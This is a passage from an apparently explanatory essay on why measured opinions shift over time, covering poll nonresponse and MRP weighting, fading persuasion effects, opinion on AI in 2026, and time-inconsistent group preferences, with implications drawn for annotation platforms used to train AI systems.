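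Gelman, Goel and colleagues, in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, point out that respondents' recalled 2008 votes shifted in those polls along with their current preferences. Among registered voters surveyed by the Pew Research Center, Obama led 51–42 in September, and the candidates were tied at 46 in early October. Over the same period, the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%, while the share who recalled voting for John McCain, his opponent that year, rose from 32% to 37%. Since nobody's 2008 vote could have changed in those three weeks, either the debate had altered what people remembered or Obama's past voters had become less willing to answer. Pew interviewed different people each time, so its data could not show which.

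The researchers therefore used a poll they had run on the Xbox gaming console, where the same people could answer every day. They analysed 83,283 people who had taken part at least once before the debate. These people gave 336,805 interviews in all, about four each. When they joined, participants had stated their party, ideology, 2008 vote, age, sex, race, education and state.

Xbox users don't resemble the electorate. Men made up 93% of the panel but 47% of voters in the 2008 exit poll, and people under 30 made up 66% of the panel but 18% of voters. The researchers had to correct for these differences before drawing conclusions about voters in general.

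### Weighting the sample back into balance

Post-stratification is the standard correction. A pollster divides the population into cells, such as white male college graduates aged 30–44 in California, estimates opinion within each cell, and weights each cell by its share of the population. In the bank-rule example, each group would count for half, and estimated support would be 50% on both days.

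The difficulty is that cells multiply quickly. Two sexes, four racial groups, four age bands, four levels of education and 51 places of residence (the states and the District of Columbia) make 6,528 cells, and the Xbox sample had about 7,500 respondents a day. Many cells would contain one person or nobody. Multilevel regression and post-stratification, or MRP, gets round this by borrowing information between cells:

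1. Fit a model that predicts each person's vote from their characteristics. The log-odds of supporting Obama are a baseline plus one effect each for the person's age band, sex, race, education and state.
2. Pull effects estimated from few people towards the average for that characteristic. If only six people in a small state answered and all six backed Romney, the model treats the state as leaning towards Romney instead of unanimous.
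3. Use the model to estimate support in all 6,528 cells, including the empty ones.
4. Multiply each estimate by the cell's share of the electorate, and add up the results.

Gelman and colleagues repeated this for every day of the campaign's last six weeks, using answers from that day and the three before it. They took the cell shares from the 2008 exit poll.

After demographic weighting, the Xbox panel showed the same drop as the ordinary polls, with Obama losing six points in the four days after the debate. The weighting failed because, within each demographic group, Democrats had become less likely than Republicans to take part. Among male Californian graduates in their thirties and early forties, for example, a larger share of respondents were Republicans after the debate. Weighting corrected the number of these men in the sample but not the share who were Republicans.

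The researchers then added party, ideology and 2008 vote to the model, which raised the number of cells to 176,256. Obama's loss shrank to between two and three points, and he kept his lead throughout the campaign.

Most media pollsters had avoided weighting by party because it can hide real changes in opinion. If a voter abandons the Democrats and Obama on the same day, weighting the sample back to its old share of Democrats removes that change. If party and vote always moved together, the weighted estimate would never change. The Xbox panel avoided this problem because people had stated their party before the debate, so someone who switched to Romney stayed in the same cell and the switch still counted. The results were similar when the researchers used only first interviews, in which people gave their party and their vote at the same time. This suggests that pollsters without a panel can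 also weight by party, though it might not work for an event that changes people's party allegiance.

MRP still assumes that within each cell, the people who answer resemble those who don't. If disheartened Democrats stopped answering while loyal ones continued, even the smaller drop would be wrong. The research organisation RAND ran a separate panel that provides a check, because it paid 3,666 people two dollars an interview and about 80% responded each time, compared with under 10% for Pew. Obama's share of the two-party vote fell to a low of 51% in the RAND panel and 50% in the corrected Xbox data. In Pew's polls it fell from 55% to 48%.

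The Xbox participants had to find the poll on the console's home page and choose to answer it. Chatbot users also choose whether to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so this feedback is probably more exposed to this problem than contractors' work on fixed shifts.

### Small net changes and larger individual ones

An average can stay stable while many people change their minds in opposite directions. Using the answers of 12,425 Xbox participants who responded in both the week before the debate and the week after it, Gelman and colleagues estimate that 3% of the electorate changed their answer. Only 0.5% moved from Obama to Romney and 0.2% moved the other way, while the largest group went from Obama to undecided or another candidate. The researchers caution that other panels have found much more individual switching than net change.

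*How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) covers 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. In each, interviewers asked people before the election how they intended to vote, and afterwards how they had voted. The two answers matched for 71% of people first interviewed sixty days before the election, and for 88% of those first interviewed on the last day before it. Le Pennec and Pons conclude that between 17% and 29% of voters make up their minds in the final two months, depending on whether the 12% whose answers still differed on the last day decided late or misreported. Over the same period, the gap between predicted and final vote shares fell by only about five points, because many individual changes cancelled out.

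This conflicts less with the Xbox result than it seems to. A rise of 17 points spread evenly over 60 days is about two points a week, and matches rose more slowly in the United States than in the other countries. Le Pennec and Pons also found no effect from 56 televised debates, and could rule out an average debate contributing more than 3% of the total increase in matching answers. An earlier laboratory experiment found that debates had large immediate effects on viewers' opinions of the candidates, so the effects may disappear within one to three days.

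Their method also helps separate lasting change from noise. If people's policy views had been shifting during the campaign, those interviewed two months before the election would have contradicted their later answers more often than those interviewed the day before it. The researchers found no such pattern on policy questions, which suggests that most contradictions were random. But people did change which issue they considered most important and what they believed about the candidates. A system that learns from overall verdicts ("which answer is better?") would pick up these shifts in attention even if people's underlying policy views stayed the same.

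### Gun control after mass shootings

A mass shooting should be a strong test of whether news changes policy views, because nearly everyone hears about it and its connection to policy is obvious. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans whether laws on the sale of firearms should be stricter. In October 2017, 60% said yes, and in March 2018, a few weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, 67% said yes. By that October, the figure had fallen to 61%.

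Gallup had recorded a larger jump in support for gun control after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, from 43% the year before to 58%, and then a fall to 49% within ten months. But Rogowski and Tucker (2018), in *Critical Events and Attitude Change*, used a nationally representative panel survey and found no evidence that support rose after Sandy Hook or that supporters and opponents moved further apart. They attribute this to politicians already being so divided over guns that citizens interpreted the shooting through their existing views.

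The disagreement may arise partly because people who favour stricter laws are keener to talk to a pollster after a shooting. This is unlikely to explain all of it. If 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans wanted stricter laws, a five-point shift from Republicans to Democrats among respondents would raise the total by only 2.5 points. Pew recorded a shift of that size in recalled votes in 2012. Rogowski and Tucker also found no rise when they compared separate groups of respondents instead of following individuals, even though that comparison does not remove the effect of changes in who responds.

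Wording and timing probably also matter. Someone can want "stricter" laws in general in the week of a shooting without reconsidering any particular law, much as voters in election campaigns change what they think is important while keeping their policy views. A panel that interviews people months apart can miss a brief peak. Gallup's comparison for Sandy Hook covers more than a year, so it may overstate the shooting's effect by including the effects of other events.

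The political scientists Benjamin Newman and Todd Hartman compared people who lived near the site of a mass shooting with people who lived further away, and found more support for gun control nearby. David Barney and Brian Schaffner disputed this. Using a panel survey that interviewed the same people over time, they reported that Democrats near a shooting became more supportive and Republicans less supportive. Newman and Hartman replied that many people in the panel had already lived near an earlier shooting, so their "before" interviews took place after they had been exposed.

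Comparisons by distance measure how much more opinion moves near an event than far from it, while comparisons over time measure how much it moves overall. If a shooting raises support by five points across the country and by eight points nearby, a national panel will show a rise of about five, and a comparison of near and far will show three. The comparison by distance will also show three if the shooting has no effect nationally and raises support by three points nearby. Newman and Hartman's finding is therefore compatible with Rogowski and Tucker's. Comparisons by distance also have their own composition problem, because shootings are more common in populous places, which differ politically from the rest of the country.

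The surge in support after each shooting seems mostly temporary, and for Sandy Hook there is good evidence against a lasting change in the average. Gallup's figure rose from 43% in 2011 to 60% in 2017, but a rise over six years has too many possible causes to attribute it to particular shootings.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Experiments avoid many of these difficulties because they assign the message at random. In January 2006 the re-election campaign of the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let researchers randomise when its television advertisements would start in 18 media markets, and how many would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, tracked opinion through brief daily telephone interviews while the campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio. According to *The Persuasive Effects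 of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, Perry's standing was 4.7 points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran. A week later the difference was −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The radio advertisements had no significant effect.

Weekly figures can't show how an effect fades from day to day. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated this by matching records of advertising in each media market with the dates of survey interviews. They report that the effect had a half-life of about four days in the 2000 presidential election and one to two days in the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House, where no effect was measurable after about five days. Advertisements in the 2006 races had about five times as much effect on the day they ran as those in the presidential race, presumably because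 voters knew less about the candidates.

The presidential half-life depends heavily on the curve that the researchers fitted, and ranges from two to eleven days. The most familiar curve, exponential decay, removes the same proportion of the effect each day. A power curve drops quickly at first and then levels off. With the decay parameter that Hill and colleagues estimated, the share remaining after a given number of days is about (days + 1)^−0.62. The table compares their exponential and power estimates with exponential decay at the four-day half-life they report:

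| Days since the advertisement | Exponential, half-life 4 days | Exponential, half-life 11 days | Power curve, half-life 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 88% | 51% |
| 7 | 30% | 64% | 28% |
| 14 | 9% | 41% | 19% |
| 42 | 0.1% | 7% | 10% |

The two curves that fitted best both dropped steeply and then flattened. One was the power curve. The other showed 80% of the effect gone after three days, so the four-day half-life may be too long. In all the fitted curves, roughly 5–10% of the effect remained after six weeks. A constant four-day half-life would have left almost none, so it would describe the data poorly even if half the effect did disappear in the first four days. This matters for systems that give recent judgements more weight, because many of them discount old data at a constant rate.

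Hill and colleagues explain the shape by supposing that people handle messages in two ways. Most form an opinion from whatever they remember when someone asks, so the effect disappears once they forget the message. A minority evaluate the message when they receive it and can remember their judgment after forgetting the message. The first group resembles the people who construct their answers on the spot, and accounts for the steep early drop.

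Temporary opinions still affect decisions made while they last. Hill and colleagues analysed county votes from 2000 and found that advertisements from the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. The small part of the effect that persists can also add up. They simulated a presidential race in which one side ran two advertisements a day and the other ran one, and the last week contributed about as much to the final result as the five weeks before it.

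The effects of written arguments seem to last longer than those of advertisements. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that reading a single opinion piece moved people by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that a substantial effect lasted at least a month. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) describe those effects as falling by about half over ten days and then holding steady. In their own experiments, people read or watched partisan news about legalising marijuana or breaking up technology companies. Some effects were still detectable a week later, but the evidence for others was only suggestive.

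Repeating a message makes its effect last longer, though not indefinitely. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a five-wave study of 2,588 people who received either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages were initially no more persuasive than one, but a week later 83% of their effect remained, compared with 32% for a single message. After eight weeks the difference had gone, and only 6–8% of people remained persuaded. Baum and colleagues wanted to measure the cumulative effect of repeated exposure, but concluded that detecting it would require an unrealistic number of participants.

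Some of the fading may come from how people answer surveys rather than from persuasion wearing off. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* raises the possibility that people who have just read an argument give the answer they think the researchers want, and no longer feel that pressure weeks later. If so, the first survey overstated how much opinion had changed, and the later one is closer to what people thought all along.

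Coverage of a bank failure, unlike an advertisement, may continue for weeks. Hill and colleagues suggest that a steady flow of communication can sustain short-term effects, so the shift in opinion might last while the story runs and fade when coverage stops. Its fading wouldn't mean that the original reaction was mistaken, because depositors may still face the same risk after they stop thinking about the failed bank.

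### Opinion on AI in the autumn of 2026

The rise in Americans' concern about AI is a clear example of a lasting change in opinion. Each year Pew asks adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, and 52% in 2023, when many people were trying chatbots for the first time. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. It was 52% in the June 2026 survey, which sampled 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points.

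The effect of the warnings about AI in September 2026 is harder to judge. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports rising concern in a poll taken on September 18–21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain after a week of such warnings. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30 after "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

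Both may be right, because a warning that AI could escape human control gives people little reason to change their minds about how it affects their daily lives. A change in who answered the polls is unlikely to explain a large rise in concern. In the American YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If alarm had made Democrats more willing to answer, raising their share of the sample by five points and lowering the Republican share by the same amount, the total would have risen by only 1.2 points. But each poll questioned a separate sample at a single time, so the polls can't show whether the alarm lasted.

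Comparing polls from different organisations can even give the wrong direction of change. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported 64% in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between a news agency and a research institute. This doesn't show that concern fell by seven points over a period that included the September warnings, because the two organisations recruit respondents differently and may not offer them the same answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle option when they can, including 37% in Pew's. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, so that finding is far more reliable than any small difference between the surveys.

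Also, far more people are concerned about AI than treat it as a priority. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in late October, fewer than 0.5% of voters in one poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, and 3% in another called AI the country's most important problem. The gap existed before the warnings. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from around the start of June in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues.

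The results of a poll question can also become more sensitive over time to who is in the sample. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. A sample with ten points too many liberals and ten too few conservatives would have been wrong by 0.3 points in 2023 and by 1.7 points in 2026. A developer who found in 2023 that political mix hardly mattered for this question would need to check again.

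### What an annotation platform would have to record

Annotation platforms could make most of these corrections if they recorded more than the date of each comparison. They would also need:

- **A stable identifier for each annotator**, so that developers can follow the same person across an event. It can be a pseudonym.
- **Relevant attitudes, measured beforehand.** Age and education would not have revealed the problem in 2012. For the savings question, a platform might ask new annotators how much they trust banks and how cautious they are with money. Asking only after a failure would mix the cause with the effect.
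- **Who had the chance to answer.** Records of invitations, logins and skipped tasks show whether some kinds of people have stopped taking part.
- **The exact question**, including the instructions, the order of the options and whether annotators could choose a tie. Otherwise a redesigned form can look like a change of opinion.
- **A target population.** Someone has to decide whose opinion the system should represent before anyone can weight the answers towards it.

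Platforms should also assign questions at random across people and hours. If all the banking questions go out in the evening, weighting the answers later cannot separate the effect of the hour from the effect of the question.

With these records, a developer could separate the causes of the fall in the savings example. Suppose that 40 of the morning's 50 annotators trust banks, and 36 of them chose the reassuring answer, as did 4 of the 10 who don't. In the evening, 20 of the 50 annotators trust banks, and 7 of them chose that answer, as did 3 of the 30 who don't. The totals are still 80% and 20%. By the formula, 15 of the 60 points come from the change in who answered and 45 from changed opinions.

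Weighting both sessions to a population split evenly between the two groups gives 65% in the morning and 22.5% in the evening, a fall of 42.5 points. For a population in which 80% trust banks, the fall would be 50 points. The corrected change depends on the target population because the news affected the two groups differently.

Most annotation projects can't use full MRP, because it needs thousands of respondents, far more than the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT. With so few people, the best approach is to imitate the RAND panel by paying the same annotators to answer a small set of questions again and making sure nearly all of them do. A platform that repeated the savings question one day, one week and six weeks after the bank failed could estimate how much of the reaction fades and how quickly. On each of those dates, some annotators should be answering the question for the first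 time, in case repeated questioning makes people more consistent.

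## Time inconsistency in people and in groups

A group can plan one thing and prefer another when the date arrives, even though no member has changed their mind or learned anything new. This happens when members differ in patience and the group adds up their preferences. It is a fifth reason a group's measured preference can change, besides changes in who answers, noise, and brief or lasting changes of opinion. A single person can also abandon a plan without having learned anything, often because something tempting has become immediately available.

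### Changed, dated and inconsistent preferences

Depositors who want a reassuring answer in the morning and a cautious one after a bank fails are responding to new information and needn't be inconsistent. If someone had asked them that morning what they would want to hear after a bank failure, many might have chosen the cautious answer.

Preferences can also depend on the calendar. Someone may know in January that they will want help with tax forms in April and with travel plans in July. Their requests then change from month to month as they planned.

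Time inconsistency means planning one thing for a later date and then preferring another when the date comes, without having learned anything new. A person who decides on Monday to save Friday's pay, but on Friday would rather spend it, is time-inconsistent if nothing unexpected happened in between.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, define three properties that help to keep these cases apart:

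- People are time-consistent if they rank two plans for next week the same way today as they will next week.
- Their preferences are time-invariant if only the delay matters and the date doesn't. If they would rather have $100 at once than $110 a day later, they would choose the same way on any day of the year.
- Their preferences are stationary if postponing both options equally leaves today's ranking unchanged.

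Any two of these properties imply the third. In *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, Alcalá (2018) credits this result to the economist Yoram Halevy. A researcher can test stationarity in one sitting, but has to question people on two dates to test the other two properties. Someone who fails the stationarity test must lack at least one of the other properties, but the test doesn't show which.

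### Present bias

The standard model of an impatient but consistent person multiplies a future benefit by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit of 100 counts as 90 if it is one step away and 81 if it is two. Postponing two benefits by the same number of steps shrinks both in the same proportion, so the person's preference between them never changes.

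Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example in which a benefit d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + d). A person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values them at 100 and 55, and so takes the $100. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, the values are 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day the values are again 100 and 55, and the person takes the $100. Few people discount money this steeply, but a flatter curve of the same shape also produces reversals.

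Economists call this extra pull of immediate benefits present bias. The evidence for it is mixed. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, note that many people look time-consistent in very simple laboratory decisions, but that models with time inconsistency explain saving and exercise well.

People also differ in whether they foresee their own lapses. Evans and colleagues imagine a walk to lunch where the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. The walker values the café more overall, but the donuts are hard to resist from close by. A naive walker takes the short route, intending to reach the café, and ends up in the donut shop. A sophisticated walker expects to give in on that route and takes a longer one.

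### Engagement and what people say they want

Online platforms learn mainly from what users do, such as how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what goes wrong if a platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

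The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it is interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time until the reflective self has had enough. The second covers the time after that, when only impulse keeps the user there. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give:

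| Content | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No impulsive appeal (p = 0, q = 0.9) | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer (p = 0, q = 13/14) | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching (p = 0.8, q = 0.9) | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still (p = 5/6, q = 0.9) | 15 | 0 |

A platform that tracks only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making content harder to stop watching, sessions lengthen until p passes 5/6. At that point the reflective self expects to lose by visiting, and the user quits altogether. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

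Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat all impulsive appeal as harmful. If more tempting content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point. They assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which can't be justified from the model itself.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

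Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets also expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. People's behavior was therefore a poor guide to what they said they wanted, mainly on politics.

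The audit doesn't show time inconsistency in the strict sense, because nobody made a plan and then dropped it. The survey answers may not have been very reflective either, since people gave them straight after reading each tweet. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by these answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more tweets might get better results.

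Paid annotators who compare chatbot answers usually judge on someone else's behalf, so temptation probably affects their choices less than it affects users' clicks and session lengths. Developers who train on their own users' behaviour are more exposed to this problem.

### What a learner gets wrong if it assumes consistency

A learning algorithm that assumes people plan consistently, apart from random errors, will mistake repeatedly giving in to temptation for a preference. Evans and colleagues considered someone who goes out to lunch three times, eats at the donut shop twice, and once takes the long way round to the café. Such an algorithm infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as an error. The researchers' own algorithm, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because someone avoiding temptation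 would detour around the donut shop.

They also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The researchers count this as agreement with their algorithm, but the seven-point margin of error includes an even split. A separate experiment with 120 participants gives clearer support. These participants had seen earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, and they knew that the walker was well informed. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation of the walks. Participants in another experiment, who had no such background, more often attributed the same walks to mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences. One suggested that the walker didn't know about a closer donut shop.

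Observing more of people's behaviour may not be enough to learn what they prefer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that if people don't discount future rewards at a constant rate, their behaviour generally reveals too little about their preferences to identify the best course of action for them. A developer would need other evidence, such as what people had planned beforehand or whether they later regretted their choice.

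### Patient and impatient people in one group

Groups can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose a patient person has a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient person has one of 0.5. They must choose between a benefit of 100 for each of them at step 1 and a benefit of 138 for each at step 2. The group gives them equal weight and picks the option with the higher average value:

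| | 100 at step 1 | 138 at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient person, in advance (step 0) | 90 | 111.8 |
| Impatient person, in advance | 50 | 34.5 |
| **Group average, in advance** | **70** | **73.1** |
| Patient person, at step 1 | 100 | 124.2 |
| Impatient person, at step 1 | 100 | 69 |
| **Group average, at step 1** | **100** | **96.6** |

The group plans to wait for the 138, but takes the 100 when step 1 arrives. The patient person always prefers the 138 and the impatient person always prefers the 100, so only the strength of their preferences changes. In advance, the impatient person cares little about either option and would lose 15.5 by waiting. At step 1 that loss has doubled to 31, while the patient person's gain from waiting has risen only from 21.8 to 24.2.

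The reversal happens only if the later benefit is between about 132 and 143. Below that range the group always takes the 100, and above it the group always waits.

Jackson and Yariv show that if people value each benefit alike but discount the future differently, any weighted sum of their utilities is present-biased. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total weight on a benefit t steps away is proportional to 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve in the $100 example. A researcher who fitted one "average person" to this population's pooled choices would find someone impulsive and inconsistent, even though each member is consistent.

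Their main theorem applies not just to adding up individual utilities, but to any rule that combines them into a collective utility and meets two conditions much like Arrow's: it respects unanimous preferences (Pareto efficiency) and has no dictator. If the members discount the future differently, then under mild technical conditions the collective utility must be time-inconsistent.

The proof starts from an older result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group, as Jackson and Yariv define it, must use a single constant discount factor. Suppose the two people above compromise on 0.7. Someone now proposes changing their plan by adding 47 now, taking away 140 at the next step and adding 100 at the step after that:

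- For the patient person, the change is worth 47 − 126 + 81 = +2.
- For the impatient person, it is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = +2.
- At the group's discount factor, it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2.

Moving benefits from the middle to both ends pleases the impatient person, who cares most about the beginning, and the patient person, who cares more about the end, but the group rejects the change. For any compromise discount factor, the group will reject some similar change that both members want. The group can avoid this only by adopting one member's factor, 0.9 or 0.5, and the rest of the proof shows that it must then follow that member's preferences entirely.

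This argument applies only when there are benefits or costs on at least three dates. If the group only chooses between single benefits on known dates, a factor of 0.7 works well. The group would take the 100 both in advance and at step 1, and it would never overrule a unanimous preference.

*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) extends this solution to single benefits whose arrival date is uncertain. For each member, the group finds the certain delay that the member considers equivalent to the uncertain one, then averages these delays. If a benefit is equally likely to arrive immediately or after two steps, the equivalent delay is about 0.95 steps for the patient person and 0.68 for the impatient one, so the group treats it as 0.81. Postponing every option by five steps adds five to each of these delays and leaves the ranking unchanged. With this method, the group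 gives up the usual way of handling risk, which is to average discounted values over the possible dates.

### The laboratory test

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose for others with different discount factors. Sixty participants made 38 choices that each set the payoffs of a group of three. The researchers assigned discount factors to the group members and, in the main sessions, showed participants the resulting payoffs.

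In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount whichever option was chosen. An immediate benefit of 105 paid the first two members 105 each, while a benefit of 160 one step later paid them 32 and 144. When the researchers delayed both options by a step, the payoffs became 21 and 95 for the earlier benefit and 6 and 130 for the later one. Anyone trying to maximise the total would choose the earlier benefit in the first case (210 against 176) and the later benefit in the second (136 against 116). More than a third of participants made both of these choices.

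Across all such pairs, three quarters of participants were present-biased and only one of the 60 was consistent. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total payoff. The rest also seemed to dislike inequality, most of them only slightly.

But participants never had to wait until a later date and choose again. Millner and Heal point out that the experiment tested only stationarity. To test time consistency, the researchers would have had to let participants choose a plan, then deliver its first benefit and ask whether they wanted to continue. The experiment is good evidence that people give weight to both patient and impatient members when they choose for a group, but not that they would go back on a plan.

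### Carrying the original weights forward

Millner and Heal mainly object to the theorem's definition of time consistency, which includes the assumption that the group's ranking doesn't depend on the date. If the ranking may depend on the date, a group can keep to its plans without a dictator. To do so, it has to carry its original weights forward, multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor at every step.

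In the example, the weights are equal at step 0 and change to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5 at step 1, or about 64% and 36%. The average value of the 100 is still 100, but the average value of the 138 is now 104.5, so the group waits as it planned.

The drawback is that the patient person's relative weight grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step. After ten steps it is about 357 to 1, and the impatient person has practically no say.

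Millner and Heal defend such unequal weights with a story about twins who split an inheritance equally at age 60. Ada spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who again gave the twins equal weight and ignored the past would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

This defence is weaker when people share the same benefits. In the example with 100 and 138, the impatient person loses the first decision, gets nothing in return, and has less weight in the next one. Carrying the weights forward means that impatient people have most of their influence early, but it doesn't guarantee that they win any decisions.

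There is some evidence that households behave this way. Millner and Heal cite a household spending study by the economist Abi Adams and colleagues that rejected a single fixed discount factor but found considerable support for weights that shift over time. Alcalá shows that the same shifting weights can arise when people with different discount factors share consumption and savings efficiently.

Millner and Heal think that fresh weights describe some decisions better, especially those made by a succession of different people. They imagine a country with enough oil to last for generations, where the people alive at any given time decide how much to extract. Past citizens can't hold present ones to their plan, so each generation is likely to weigh its own members' views anew. Millner and Heal offer this as a prediction and don't argue that it would be fair.

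### Asking the public afresh every hour

A system that asks its public every hour and gives everyone equal weight each time is using fresh weights. It can therefore produce the reversals that Jackson and Yariv describe, but how much those reversals matter depends on what the system asks.

Most comparisons of chatbot answers concern which answer is better now and involve no trade-off between dates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It matters if the public's responses guide decisions whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times, such as when to spend a shared budget.

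Asking more often doesn't cause more reversals. If each step in the example is a year, the group prefers to wait for the 138 until about five months before the 100 is due, then switches to the 100 and never switches back. A system that asked every month would detect this switch slightly later than one that asked more often. Either system would take the 100 if it acted on the latest answers, whereas one that committed a year ahead would wait for the 138.

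If the options are only hours apart, the effect almost disappears, because people with yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 both value a benefit an hour from now almost as much as the same benefit now. Hourly reversals would matter only for things that people discount steeply within a day, which may include food and entertainment.

Whether the group's preference reverses also depends on how the answers are combined. In a simple vote between the 100 and the 138, the result can't reverse because neither person ever changes their vote, though votes among several plans can form a cycle. A reward model is more vulnerable to reversals because, in the Bradley-Terry model, people choose more reliably when they care more. If each person's choices follow that model, with 20 points of value counting as one point of score, pooled support for the 138 falls from 53% in advance to 47% at step 1, even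 though neither person's preferred option changes.

Reversals are most harmful when a group can keep postponing the same task. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a similar impossibility for AI agents that serve several people or goals, and illustrates it with an agent that adds up the values of work and play. Play gives 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1, working forever 3, and playing once before working forever 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow, but tomorrow it makes the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which it values least of the three plans. A public could put off an unpleasant but worthwhile task hour after hour in the same way, if enough of its members discounted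 steeply over an hour.

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which carries the old weights forward but mixes in some of the current ones at each step. If the two people in the earlier example kept 90% of the carried-forward weights, and the group's discount factor were 0.9, the patient person's relative weight would level off at 5 to 1, and the group would still wait for the 138. Pitis also simulated an agent whose taste for play gradually changed over ten steps. Keeping 90% of the old weights gave the first step's planner a value of 3.105 out of a possible 3.2, compared with 2.635 for fresh weights, and the agent still adopted the new taste after 15 steps.

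Any scheme that carries weights forward needs a starting date and an estimate of each person's discount factor. A household that shares an assistant for years could plausibly provide both. A platform whose annotators come and go has no natural starting date, and its newcomers never took part in the original plan. It therefore resembles the oil-rich country more than the twins, and fresh weights are the more reasonable default for it.

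The platform should ask some of the same people both in advance and on the date itself. If the group's answer reverses but no individual's does, the later answer gives no new information about which option anyone prefers, so the platform shouldn't follow it just because it is more recent.

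## Giving recent judgements more weight

The simplest way to follow changing opinion is to give recent answers more weight than old ones. Every method for doing this has a setting for how quickly old answers lose weight. If they lose it too slowly, the system reflects what people used to think, while losing it too quickly makes the results mostly chance and lets every brief reaction to the news change them. The best setting depends on how fast opinion is moving, which developers rarely know in advance.

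### How long to average

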